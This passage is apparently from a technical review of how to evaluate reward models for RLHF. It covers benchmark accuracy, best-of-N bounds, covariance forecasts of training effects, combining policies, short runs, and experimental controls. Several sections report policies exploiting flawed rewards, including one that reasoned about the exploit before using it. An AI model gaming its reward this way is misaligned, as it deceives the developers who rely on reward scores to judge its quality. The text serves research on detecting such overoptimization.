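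Length also complicates the use of accuracy on human votes. A baseline that always prefers the longer response agrees with 59.8% of the votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieve. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter response, Nemotron-340B agreed with them most often, but its policy finished last. InternLM2-7B agreed with them less than half the time, and its policy finished third. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on checkable answers stayed the same. Accuracy on human votes may therefore predict votes on the policies partly because the same superficial features raise both.

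### Best-of-N as a substitute

Best-of-N sampling is closer to training than ranking a fixed set of pairs, because the reward model scores a policy's own responses and the evaluator measures the true reward of the highest-scoring ones. It also takes little compute, because the same responses can be reused for every candidate reward model. Frick and colleagues sampled 128,000 responses for their DPO data, only about a quarter more than Wang and colleagues generate in a single 200-step run.

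One set also gives results for every smaller N. With M responses to a prompt, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, and tᵢ the true reward of the i-th, the average true reward of best-of-N is

Σ (from i = N to M) tᵢ · C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. The fraction is the probability that response i has the highest score in a random group of N. An evaluator can therefore plot the true reward against N and see whether it starts to fall. On a set of programming problems, Frick and colleagues found such a fall for many reward models with no more than 32 responses.

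The amount of optimization follows from N alone. If u is the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response, the best of N has a density of N·uᴺ⁻¹ over u, where a single random response has a density of 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

KL = ∫ N·uᴺ⁻¹ · log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula assumes that the policy almost never writes the same response twice and that scores don't tie. For N = 16, it gives a KL divergence of 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. For the N = 1,280 that Wen and colleagues used, in an experiment that needed 3.5 million responses, it gives 6.2. Each further unit of divergence requires an N about 2.7 times as large, so a divergence of 20 would take roughly 1.3 billion responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning often goes further, as it did with the summarisation policy that Ono and colleagues trained. KL divergences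 aren't directly comparable between the two methods, but best-of-N sampling with any practical N can't show how a reward model scores the responses that such a policy writes.

The strongest evidence for accuracy benchmarks comes from best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on seven sets of tasks, having each model choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt. A model's average result correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score (95% interval about 0.82 to 0.91). Accuracy on factual questions was the best single predictor. Accuracy on mathematics predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

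A high correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 scores is expected because the tasks are so similar. In RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, and in best-of-16 it has to pick a good response out of sixteen. The 113 reward models also range from very weak to very strong, which makes any sensible test look predictive.

The agreement did not hold under PPO, where reward models from a different lineage than the policy did badly despite high benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues report the same pattern for other benchmarks. Across the 17 reward models in their PPO experiment, scores on five benchmarks had pairwise correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, so no benchmark could predict PPO results much better than the others, and a developer would have learned almost nothing new from adding a second accuracy benchmark of this kind.

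In the vote experiment, the best-of-K scores in the table have a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings of the policies, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.90. Without Athene-RM-70B, the correlation is 0.28. This should have been a favourable case for best-of-N, because the preferred response in each DPO pair was the reward model's best of 16. But the best-of-K scores measure correctness, whereas the voters chose what they liked. InternLM2-7B scored the correct program higher in only 44% of pairs on the programming problems, yet the voters liked the policy trained with it.

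Even with the same measure of quality, best-of-N can rank reward models differently from reinforcement learning, for three reasons. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it doesn't reveal low reward variance. It doesn't update the policy, so an error on one prompt can't spread to another. It also limits the damage from rare responses. In the earlier toy example, a worthless response appears once in a thousand samples and gets the highest score. Best-of-16 returns it 1.6% of the time, best-of-1,280 returns it 72% of the time, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes it 96% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at best-of-16 would think the reward model was nearly harmless.

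A poor best-of-N result is more informative than a good one. If a reward model can't pick good responses from the policy's current output, it is unlikely to guide training well. After a good result, the reward model may fail later in training or improve the policy too slowly.

### A benchmark checked on six reward models

Benchmark papers now often include a test against trained policies, but these can be too small to support the papers' claims. *Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, measures whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 prompts has two responses of similar general quality, one that follows the user's stated criteria and one that ignores them. The best reward model tested chose correctly about three quarters of the time.

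The experimenters validated the benchmark with six reward models from two families, using each for best-of-16 sampling and then for PPO, with a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter language model judged the answers. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and judged quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older benchmarks of personal preference, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper concludes that accuracy on its benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

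Six reward models are too few to support that conclusion. A random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.37 about 25% of the time and 0.26 about 33% of the time. Significance at the two-sided 5% level would require a correlation of about 0.89. The paper's narrow confidence intervals show that the benchmark measures each reward model's accuracy precisely, over roughly a thousand prompts, but there are only six observations for testing whether accuracy predicts anything about training.

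The comparison with the older benchmarks is also biased towards the new one. The judge scored the policies on the same queries and user criteria that the experimenters had used to write the new benchmark's responses, whereas the older benchmarks were used to predict results for users and queries they did not contain. A fairer test would judge the policies on criteria that none of the benchmarks had used.

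### What theory can guarantee

If the true reward is known, an evaluator can compare the reward model with it without training a policy. Wen and colleagues cite two distances between reward functions, EPIC (Gleave et al., 2021) and STARC (Skalse et al., 2024). Both first remove differences that don't affect which responses are best, such as an added constant or a change of scale. A small distance guarantees that the best policy for one reward function has low regret under the other.

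For a language model that writes one response to each prompt, a distance of this kind is closely related to the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores for the same prompt. Wen and colleagues tested that correlation as one alternative to accuracy. With five responses per prompt, it predicted the PPO results only marginally better than accuracy did (0.69 against 0.67). Distances that ignore scale are also less suitable for optimizers that depend on it, such as RLOO with a fixed β.

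A more basic problem is that the distance depends on which responses the evaluator includes. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024), which Wen and colleagues also cite, proves that low error on the training data doesn't guarantee low regret. The toy example, with one misjudged response in a thousand, shows how this can happen.

Best-of-N does come with a guarantee, which follows from a short argument. Let ε be the average absolute difference between the score and the true reward over the starting policy's responses, after putting both on the same scale. A response can be the winner only if it is among the N samples, so no method of picking a winner can make it more than N times as likely as it was. The average error over the winners is therefore at most Nε. Picking by score instead of by true reward can cost this much twice, once by overrating the response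 it picks and once by underrating the one it should have picked:

regret of best-of-N ≤ 2Nε

If the true reward ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.001, best-of-16 loses at most 0.032. The bound is loose, but it holds whatever form the errors take.

The same argument guarantees almost nothing about a trained policy. With scores between 0 and 1, the exact solution to the training objective can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. To guarantee an average error below 0.1 on the trained policy's responses at β = 0.1, ε would have to be below 0.0000045. A benchmark of a few thousand prompts couldn't verify an error that small, and the argument doesn't apply to most benchmarks because their responses come from other models.

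## Can the result of training be forecast from samples?

The result of training can be partly forecast from samples. Using a few thousand samples from the current policy, Wang and colleagues correctly forecast how edits to a reward model would change the policy's formatting and length over 200 training steps. They also forecast which edits would help or harm true reward in the first 30 steps, but the ranking of one set of edits had reversed by step 200. Other shortcuts include combining existing policies, stopping training early and training a smaller policy. Each can fail to show what happens once the policy has moved far from its starting point.

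### The covariance forecast

The forecast concerns a team that replaces one reward model with another and wants to know how the policy's responses will change. It follows from a single policy update. Suppose the update multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(η·r(y)), where η is a small step size. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the new probability is approximately

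π(y) · [1 + η(r(y) − r̄)]

where r̄ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Let f(y) be any feature that someone can count in a response, such as the number of headers. Its average changes by

η · Σ π(y) f(y) (r(y) − r̄) = η · Cov(f, r)

The old reward model would have changed the average by η·Cov(f, r_old), so the effect of switching is the difference between the two:

change in f ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr), where Δr = r_new − r_old

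The covariance is computed over responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. Early in training, κ is roughly η times the number of steps. For a small edit, the exact solution to the training objective gives the same formula with κ = 1/β.

Suppose four equally likely responses have 0, 2, 4 and 6 headers, and the new reward model changes their scores by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The average number of headers is 3 and the average change in score is 0, so the covariance is

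[(−3)(0.3) + (−1)(0.1) + (1)(−0.1) + (3)(−0.3)] / 4 = −0.5

Headers should therefore become rarer. If κ = 0.1 and the old reward model scored all four responses equally, the forecast and the exact result are both a drop of 0.05 headers. With κ = 10, the forecast is a drop of 5 headers, which is impossible because the average is only 3. The exact drop is 2.7. The forecast still gets the direction right, but it overstates the drop because the formula ignores how the covariance shrinks as responses with many headers disappear.

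Headers can become rarer even if the new reward model doesn't penalise them. If long answers tend to have more headers and the new model penalises length, the covariance is still negative. A more obvious method, which measures how far a response's score falls when only the headers are deleted, would miss this. Wang and colleagues call this fall the "price" of headers, and they tested forecasts based on prices alongside those based on covariance.

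### Fifty-four runs with forecasts fixed beforehand

The test required edits to the reward model with known effects on its scores. Wang and colleagues retrained the model on extra pairs, each containing a response and a copy with one feature removed. By shifting the labels on these pairs, they changed how much the model rewarded headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of external links. They made eight edited models with different combinations of changes. A ninth model, the placebo, was trained on the same pairs with labels that left these rewards unchanged.

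The experimenters then trained each of six partly trained policies for 200 more steps under each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy, scored them with all the reward models and finalized their forecasts. This took 3,200 responses per policy, about 3% of the number that a single run generates.

Two of the edits made responses grow until many hit the length limit, 48% for one edit and 30% for the other. The experimenters excluded both under a rule they had written beforehand. Including them changes the forecast's overall result by only one percentage point.

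The other six edits and four features give 24 changes to predict. For 20 of them, the forecast had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 went in that direction by the end of training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because training on a reward model that rewards headers more should produce more headers, and the forecasts based on prices also got all 20 right. The two methods differ in how well they predict the size of the changes.

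| What the forecast covers | Explained by covariance | Explained by prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three together | 82% | 50% |
| All three, training with GRPO | 75% | 55% |

These percentages measure errors against a forecast of no change. Length rose under all six edits, so predicting the average rise for every edit would have explained about 87% of the six average changes in length, compared with 91% for the covariance forecast. But that would have required knowing the average rise in advance. The covariance forecast got the direction right before training, with a coefficient close to the one that fitted headers.

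Each feature in the table has its own value of κ, fitted to the results. In a stricter test, the team kept the values of κ from the earlier runs and forecast the effects of three real upgrades, which replaced the reward model with one trained on more data or built from a different language model. The forecast explained 66% of the change and got all seven of its consistent signs right. It failed most clearly on a Llama-based reward model, under which the policy added 3.5 times as many headers as forecast.

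For GRPO, the forecast first has to divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on each prompt, as the algorithm does.

### Forecasting the true reward

The feature f can be any number attached to a response, including its true reward. Wang and colleagues used the average score from two stronger reward models as the true reward. The table shows their forecasts for the six edits and the changes they observed, relative to the placebo. The first three columns show whether the edit raised or lowered the value of each feature. The changes are in standard deviations.

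| Headers | Lists | Summaries | Covariance with true reward | Change at steps 20–30 | Change at steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | down | up | −0.011 | −0.015 | −0.064 |
| up | down | down | −0.009 | −0.029 | −0.104 |
| up | up | up | −0.005 | 0.000 | −0.024 |
| up | up | down | 0.000 | −0.003 | −0.184 |
| down | down | down | +0.003 | +0.006 | −0.118 |
| down | up | down | +0.011 | +0.010 | −0.220 |

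The forecast ranked the edits almost correctly over the first 30 steps, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.94 for overrating, which is how much higher the original reward model scored the policy's responses than the two stronger models did. A random order of six edits would reach 0.94 less than 1% of the time.

By the end, both correlations were −0.77. The edit in the last row had the best forecast and the best early result but finished worst. A team that ran 30 steps of real training instead of using the forecast would still have picked that edit.

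With only six edits, a correlation of −0.77 could be due to chance. However, the reversal appeared for all six policies and again in two later batches, including one with GRPO. Those batches reused the same edited reward models, so they confirm the reversal for these edits but don't show that it is common. The early differences were also small. No edit changed the true reward by more than 0.03 standard deviations in the first 30 steps, whereas the largest change by the end was 0.22.

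The three real upgrades kept their forecast order. Under the best one, the true reward had risen by 0.07 standard deviations early on and 0.27 by step 200. Under the Llama-based one, the corresponding gains were 0.04 and 0.07. Three reward models would fall into the forecast order by chance one time in six, so the order alone is weak evidence, but the forecast direction was also right for every upgrade and policy. None of the upgrades lowered the value of headers, which may be why they behaved differently from the edits.

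Wang and colleagues rescaled the edited models' scores to have equal spread, because the scale of the scores affects RLOO and could have caused the reversal. The ranking still reversed. They then found that overrating late in training was highest where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, and that it moved furthest after edits that made headers less valuable. In a follow-up planned in advance, the policy again moved further after such an edit, but the true reward did not fall correspondingly, so distance is at best part of the explanation.

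New samples taken at step 400 of the follow-up show that the incentive can change during training. At β = 0.02, after a cut in the value of formatting, the covariance between formatting and the change in reward was twice its original size. At β = 0.005, the covariance had changed sign, so an edit that discouraged formatting at the start now encouraged it. The paper's remedy is to recompute the covariance at a checkpoint, but that requires training up to that point first.

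A forecast of overrating also predicts quality poorly. Across 13 earlier repairs to the same reward model, such as length penalties and checks by a stronger judge, the covariance had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the change in overrating at step 100, but 0.40 with the change in true reward. A repair can lower overrating without improving the policy's responses if it lowers their scores on the original reward model. The experimenters already knew the outcomes when they designed the covariance calculation.

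### What β changes and what it doesn't

Wang and colleagues also measured how the response to an edit depends on the KL coefficient. They raised the value of headers and lists, trained for 400 steps, and fitted the extra formatting with the curve

change after t steps = A · (1 − exp(−t/τ))

A is the change at which the policy levels off, and τ is the number of steps it takes to reach about 63% of A. If training led to the exact solution, A and τ would both be proportional to 1/β, and the initial rate of change would be the same at every β.

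| β | A (extra headers, bold spans and list markers per response) | τ (steps) | Initial change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial rate was about the same, as predicted. But quadrupling β should have divided A by 4, and A fell only by a factor of 1.9. The proposed explanation is that the optimizer itself pulls the policy towards its starting point, which is equivalent to adding a constant β₀ to β. With the fitted value of β₀ = 0.0065, the expected factor is (0.01 + 0.0065)/(0.0025 + 0.0065) = 1.8. On that fit, halving β from 0.005 to 0.0025 makes the optimization only about 1.3 times as strong.

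The figure of 0.0065 is not reliable as a general correction, because a second experiment gave 0.0029 after a rise in the value of formatting and zero after a cut. The source of the pull is also still a guess. The constant initial rate is more useful to evaluators, because it means a 30-step run can't show which β suits a reward model.

### Combining policies that already exist

The covariance forecast gives numbers, but an evaluator may want responses to read and judge. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, build an approximation of the trained policy without training it. They start with policies π₁ to πₙ that all came from the same starting policy π₀ but learned from other rewards, and combine them as

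π_new(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · Π [πₖ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]^αₖ

If the first policy makes a response 4 times as likely and the second makes it half as likely, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 multiply its probability by 4^0.7 × 0.5^0.3 ≈ 2.1, before rescaling. This formula gives the exact solution for the new reward when that reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and every policy is the exact solution for its own reward. In practice, the method combines next-token probabilities, which only approximates the formula.

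The weights come from a regression. The new reward model scores a small set of responses, and the experimenters subtract each prompt's average score. They then find the weights αₖ for which β · Σ αₖ log(πₖ/π₀), centred in the same way, best predicts those scores. Checking the fit on new prompts gives what they call coverage:

coverage = 1 − Σ (score − predicted score)² / Σ score²

Coverage is 1 when the existing policies account for all of the variation in the new reward model's scores within each prompt, and 0 when they predict them no better than the prompt's average does.

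The most relevant test was to predict the result of training a 0.6-billion-parameter policy with PPO on the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model. The prediction combined existing policies that had been trained on five smaller reward models from the same family. The combined policy gained as much reward as the policy trained on the 8-billion-parameter model. On 325 of 347 prompts, its token probabilities were closer to the trained policy's than those from a second training run were.

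The same method did much worse with nine existing policies trained on reward models from other groups. It recovered only 60% of the gain, less than the 70% that best-of-16 achieved. The difference comes from the reward models. A weighted sum of the five small Skywork models accounted for 87% of the variation in the large one's scores within a prompt, compared with 55% for the nine others. All the Skywork models learned from the same preference data, and the best of the small ones accounted for 84% by itself. The successful test therefore shows that the method works when a policy has already been trained on a reward model closely related to the new one. Adding more policies doesn't necessarily help, since all fourteen together recovered 88%, less than the best one alone.

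Coverage helps identify bad predictions, but only among policies from the same set. In 50 tests that each left out one policy and predicted it from the rest, Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Three of the 23 predictions with higher coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with lower coverage. The cut-off between the two groups was 0.3 for rewards computed by simple rules. It did not help with learned reward models, since all ten in one set fell below 0.3. In another set, coverage was below 0.12, but the predictions still recovered 56% to 83% of the gain.

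The optimizer matters here too. On mixtures of rule-based rewards, combinations of GRPO policies were always closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Combinations of DPO policies reached similar rewards but were closer in only 13 of 32 cases.

The main limitation for someone comparing reward models is that these tests measure the gain in the new reward model's own score, not in the true reward. An evaluator would still have to measure the true reward of the combined policy's responses, and nobody has yet checked whether that matches the true reward after real training. The method also doesn't reduce the work of a first comparison, because someone has to train the existing policies. It could help a team that has already tested several reward models on one starting policy and wants to preview the result for another.

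### Short runs

Stopping early is the simplest way to save compute, and for checkable answers there is some evidence that it works. Khatri and colleagues fit the share of problems solved, R, to the compute used, C, with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) − R₀ = (L − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the starting level, L is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. Comparing fitted ceilings is better than comparing results at the stopping point, because a recipe can learn quickly but have a low ceiling. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

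This is reassuring only for very large projects, because the fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when results are too erratic. That is about 100 times as many GPU-hours as one of Wang and colleagues' runs took. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) evaluated similar curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and found that their reliability varied with the training data and the kind of task.

The curve also can't fall, whatever the values of L, B and C_mid. That assumption is reasonable when a program checks the answers, because the policy then trains on the true reward. It may fail with a learned reward model, because the true reward can peak and then decline.

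Another approach extrapolates the policy's weights instead of its results. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training on checkable answers moves the weights along a nearly straight line. Extending the line from roughly the first 15% of steps produced policies that performed as well as fully trained ones. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same regularity to predict later weights and outputs. If weights also moved this way in training on learned reward models, an evaluator could extend the line and measure the resulting policy's true reward, including any decline. They may not, because the incentives that Wang and colleagues measured changed sign during training, and extending a straight line would miss a change of direction.

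Exploitation of a flawed reward often starts late. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a policy trained on such a reward mostly wrote honest solutions at first and exploited the flaw later. The policy began reasoning about how to exploit the reward about sixty steps before it started doing so. A short run could therefore be more informative if the evaluator looked for early signs like this as well as measuring the score.

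The starting policy's behaviour doesn't show when exploitation will become widespread. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the reward. Some policies that exploited it more often before training took much longer to reach that point, and the same policy reached it at very different times under different training recipes. A short run without exploitation therefore provides little evidence about longer runs or other recipes.

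### Smaller policies

Training a small policy instead of a large one would save even more, if the results carried over. *Proxy OPD* (2026) gives some evidence that they might. It trains a 4-billion-parameter policy, records how training changed the probability of each token, and teaches those changes to an 8-billion-parameter policy. This second stage took about 15% as long as direct reinforcement learning on the larger policy. The changes evidently help both policies, but that doesn't establish that both would rank a set of reward models in the same order.

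Overoptimization can begin at very different times in policies of different sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains policies of four sizes on a reward model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy's score from a separate gold model peaked at around step 130, and the 4-billion-parameter policy's at around step 320. The two smallest policies, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, were still near their best when the experiment ended. An evaluator who used a small policy for the same number of steps would have seen no decline.

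*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) justifies its use of a small policy by citing an earlier finding that policy size didn't affect the shape of the overoptimization curve. That finding may be compatible with the peaks at steps 130 and 320, because overoptimization curves usually plot true reward against KL divergence rather than training steps. If the only difference is that a larger policy moves further in each step, it will reach the same peak sooner. An evaluator who uses a small policy should compare it with the large one at equal KL divergence, although nobody has shown that this is enough.

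Whether a policy finds a flaw depends on more than its size. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), eight language models trained on the same flawed reward, and only two learned to exploit it. One of those two had 3 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B never learned to, even after fine-tuning on data that included a few examples of the exploit. An evaluator who picked one of the eight at random would have had a 75% chance of missing the flaw. Side effects also differ between model families. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' performance moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

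*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) studies a similar problem in pre-training, with far more data. It uses more than 20,000 training runs to test whether small models rank sets of training data in the same order as large ones. At ordinary learning rates the rank correlation was below 0.75, and it improved when the small models trained at very low learning rates. With reward models, a low learning rate could make the forecast worse, because it keeps the policy near its starting point, where the test would mostly measure the early effects that later reversed in Wang and colleagues' runs.

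An experiment could settle the matter by training small and large policies on the same set of learned reward models, for long enough to see both decline, and comparing how the two rank the reward models. None of these studies includes such an experiment.

### Responses that no sample contains

All of these methods work from responses that a policy already writes, or from changes that earlier training has produced. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of response once in 10,000 times. The 3,200 samples behind a covariance forecast then have a 73% chance of including none. A run of 200 steps draws about 100,000 responses, so it would include about ten of this kind even if training didn't make them more common.

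Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. A rare exploit missing from the calibration responses has no effect on coverage, yet it can account for most of the difference between the combined policy and the trained one.

Finding the response in the sample may not help much either. The worthless response in the earlier toy example appears once in a thousand times. If its true reward is one point below the rest, it contributes only −0.001 to the covariance between true reward and the change in score. A slight improvement on other prompts would outweigh that in the average and make the forecast for true reward positive. That forecast would be correct for the first few steps, even though the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces little except the worthless response.

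Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hamidieh and colleagues asked people to judge the trained policies. Wang and colleagues used the same two stronger reward models both to make the forecast and to judge the result.

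## How should a limited budget of training runs be spent?

A team with a limited budget should spend most of it on repeating one comparison planned in advance, and keep a few runs for controls that help explain a bad result. Many published comparisons instead report scores from one policy trained on each reward model.

### What recent papers do

Much recent work concerns generative reward models, which write an assessment of the responses before giving a verdict. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one with the help of human critiques. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) train reward models to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) compares a scoring method called FLIP with direct ratings by small language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes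 how a developer used a generative reward model to train a language model. The table lists these papers alongside five discussed earlier. A dash marks a detail that the table omits, though the paper may report it.

| Paper | Algorithm | Steps | Seeds | Starting policies | Settings | Measure of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | best checkpoint | 1 | 1 | one β, a second for some reward models | nine benchmarks |
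| Razin and colleagues | RLOO, GRPO | – | 3 | 3 | – | gold reward model |
| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | RLOO | – | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | – | – | 1 | – | language-model judge |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | GRPO | 90 | – | – | one set | – |
| *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* | GRPO | until convergence | – | 1 | one set | benchmarks |
| Lai and colleagues | – | – | – | 1 | same for both reward models | benchmarks in four areas |
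| Li and colleagues | GRPO | 100 | 1 | 1 | same for all reward models | three benchmarks |
| Wang and colleagues | RLOO, some GRPO | 200 | 1 per starting policy | 6 from one base model | same for all reward models | two stronger reward models |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | GRPO | – | – | several checkpoints | revised between runs | in-house arena, human raters |

The experiment by Li and colleagues is a clear example of the usual design. They built four reward models from the same 12-billion-parameter language model, froze them, and trained one policy on each. The four runs were otherwise identical, including the starting policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. These reward models can only compare two responses at a time, so Li and colleagues ranked the eight responses to each prompt in a tournament that eliminated a response after two losses. The winner got a reward of 1, the last-placed response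 got 0, and the rest got evenly spaced rewards in between.

| Reward model | Average accuracy on seven reward-model benchmarks | Policy: IFEval | Policy: AlpacaEval 2 | Policy: Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome-GRPO | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
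| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Only the reward model differed, so a better starting policy or more training can't explain EnGRICH's lead. The scale of the scores can't explain it either, because the eight ranks map to the same eight rewards on every prompt. The tournament therefore tests only how well a reward model orders responses.

Luck is harder to rule out. IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, has 541 prompts, so EnGRICH's 3.0-point lead over RM-NLHF is about 16 prompts. If the two policies got different results on more than about 66 prompts, that lead is not significant at the 5% level, even before allowing for variation between training runs. EnGRICH also came first on all three benchmarks, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the four policies were equally good and measurement noise were the only source of error. But all three of its scores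 came from the same policy, so one lucky training run could have raised them all.

The result is a reason to prefer this EnGRICH reward model when training this policy with GRPO for about 100 steps. It is weak evidence about the EnGRICH recipe in general, because only one reward model in the comparison was made with it. The lead also might not last in a longer run, since the ranking in Wang and colleagues' experiment reversed between step 30 and step 200.

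Teams sometimes repeat only their main comparison when they can't repeat everything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses three seeds for its central comparison and one for the rest, which it treats as exploratory. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) does much the same, with three seeds at each of two model sizes.

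*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), which compares a new training algorithm with GRPO, shows why training runs are worth repeating with different seeds. With the main seed, the new algorithm solved 8.6% of competition problems on a single attempt, against 7.6% for GRPO. With the other two seeds, it did slightly worse than GRPO (8.3% against 8.4%, and 8.2% against 8.7%). Its lead in the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was more reliable, ranging from 2.3 to 4.4 points across the three seeds.

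Training runs sometimes don't settle whether a reward helps. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two seeds to test a bonus for consistent answers. Changing the seed moved the measure of consistency by 1.3 to 2.8 points, and the bonus had no effect larger than that. The paper concludes that its evidence doesn't establish a consistent improvement.

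### Controls that separate a bad reward model from bad training

A policy can turn out badly because of the reward model, the optimizer, the prompts or the starting policy. Testing the untrained policy is the control that takes the least compute, since it needs no training run. In the table above, training with three of the four reward models made the policy slightly worse at following instructions than the untrained policy, but better at creative writing.

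A run on the true reward tests everything in the set-up except the reward model, and the normalised drop ratio requires such a run anyway. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a GRPO baseline of this general kind, which finished at 15.3% to 15.6% accuracy with 8, 12 or 16 responses per prompt and never collapsed. Runs on intrinsic rewards, which come from the policy's own outputs, were less stable, so the number of responses probably does not fully explain their instability. A team with no true reward in its own domain can test its training code on mathematics, although settings that work there may fail elsewhere.

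A run on random scores measures how much the policy gains from training alone, which for some Qwen models is a lot. A placebo reward model is used to test whether the effect of editing a reward model comes from the edit itself or from the extra training that came with it. Wang and colleagues gave their placebo extra training on pairs labelled using the original reward model's scores. If the original scored one response Δ points above another, the placebo's label was a probability of σ(Δ) that the first was better, where σ is the logistic function. For an edited model, the label on the relevant pairs was σ(Δ + δ), where δ sets the size of the edit. The placebo and the edited model differ only in these labels, so a difference between the policies trained on them comes from the edit or from chance.

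The evaluator should also plot the reward model's score and the true reward over the whole run. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO raised a learned reward model's score from 36.7 at step 150 to 45.2 at step 450, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, so selecting by score alone would have kept the worse policy. A flat score doesn't rule out a lower true reward either. Late in Wang and colleagues' runs, the original reward model's score differed from the placebo run's by at most 0.02 standard deviations, while the true reward was up to 0.22 lower.

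Tracking the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses also helps. When Ono and colleagues trained with Dr.GRPO, this accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting point.

| Reward model's score | True reward | Run on the true reward | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly rises | Hardly changes | Also fails to improve | Optimizer, prompts or starting policy |
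| Hardly rises | Hardly changes | Improves | Scores too close together, or β too large for their scale |
| Rises | Rises no more than with random scores | Improves | Reward model favours something unrelated to quality |
| Rises | Rises, then falls | Keeps rising | Overoptimization |
| Rises | Levels off at the same point for every reward model | Levels off there too | Limit of the policy or the test |
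| Collapses | Collapses | Also collapses | Unstable training |

These patterns are starting points for an investigation, since two different faults can produce the same curves. The developers of Beam saw two of the patterns. With the first version of their recipe, the policy's arena rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. With the second version, the rating levelled off early.

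They also found that the starting policy can determine how fast training works. Before reinforcement learning, they rewrote the policy's reasoning examples to be shorter and less formulaic. The starting rating stayed the same, but it then rose much faster under an identical recipe. A slow rise is therefore weak evidence against a reward model unless another reward model has done better from the same checkpoint.

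### Designs that need fewer runs

A team with many candidate reward models can screen them before training any policies. It can measure ranking accuracy, reward variance and best-of-16 results on one set of responses sampled from the policy. The screen should remove the clearly bad candidates and keep several of the others, because the most accurate reward model often isn't the one that trains the best policy.

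Successive halving saves compute by training a policy on every candidate reward model for a short time, dropping the worse half, training the rest for longer, and repeating. With eight reward models, a team might train all eight policies for 50 steps, four of them to step 100 and two to step 200. That takes 800 steps, compared with 1,600 for eight full runs.

Dropping candidates early is risky because their early ranks may not last. If Wang and colleagues had kept only the best two of their six edits after 30 steps, they would have kept the ones that finished fourth and last. Keeping three would have saved the eventual best, which was then in third place. All six edits ended below the placebo, so a team that had dropped the placebo early would have been choosing among edits that all did harm.

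For this reason, the control should run to the end. The team can also pick one dropped candidate at random and train it to the end. If that candidate overtakes the ones that were kept, the early cuts were unreliable. Every short run should follow the full run's learning-rate schedule.

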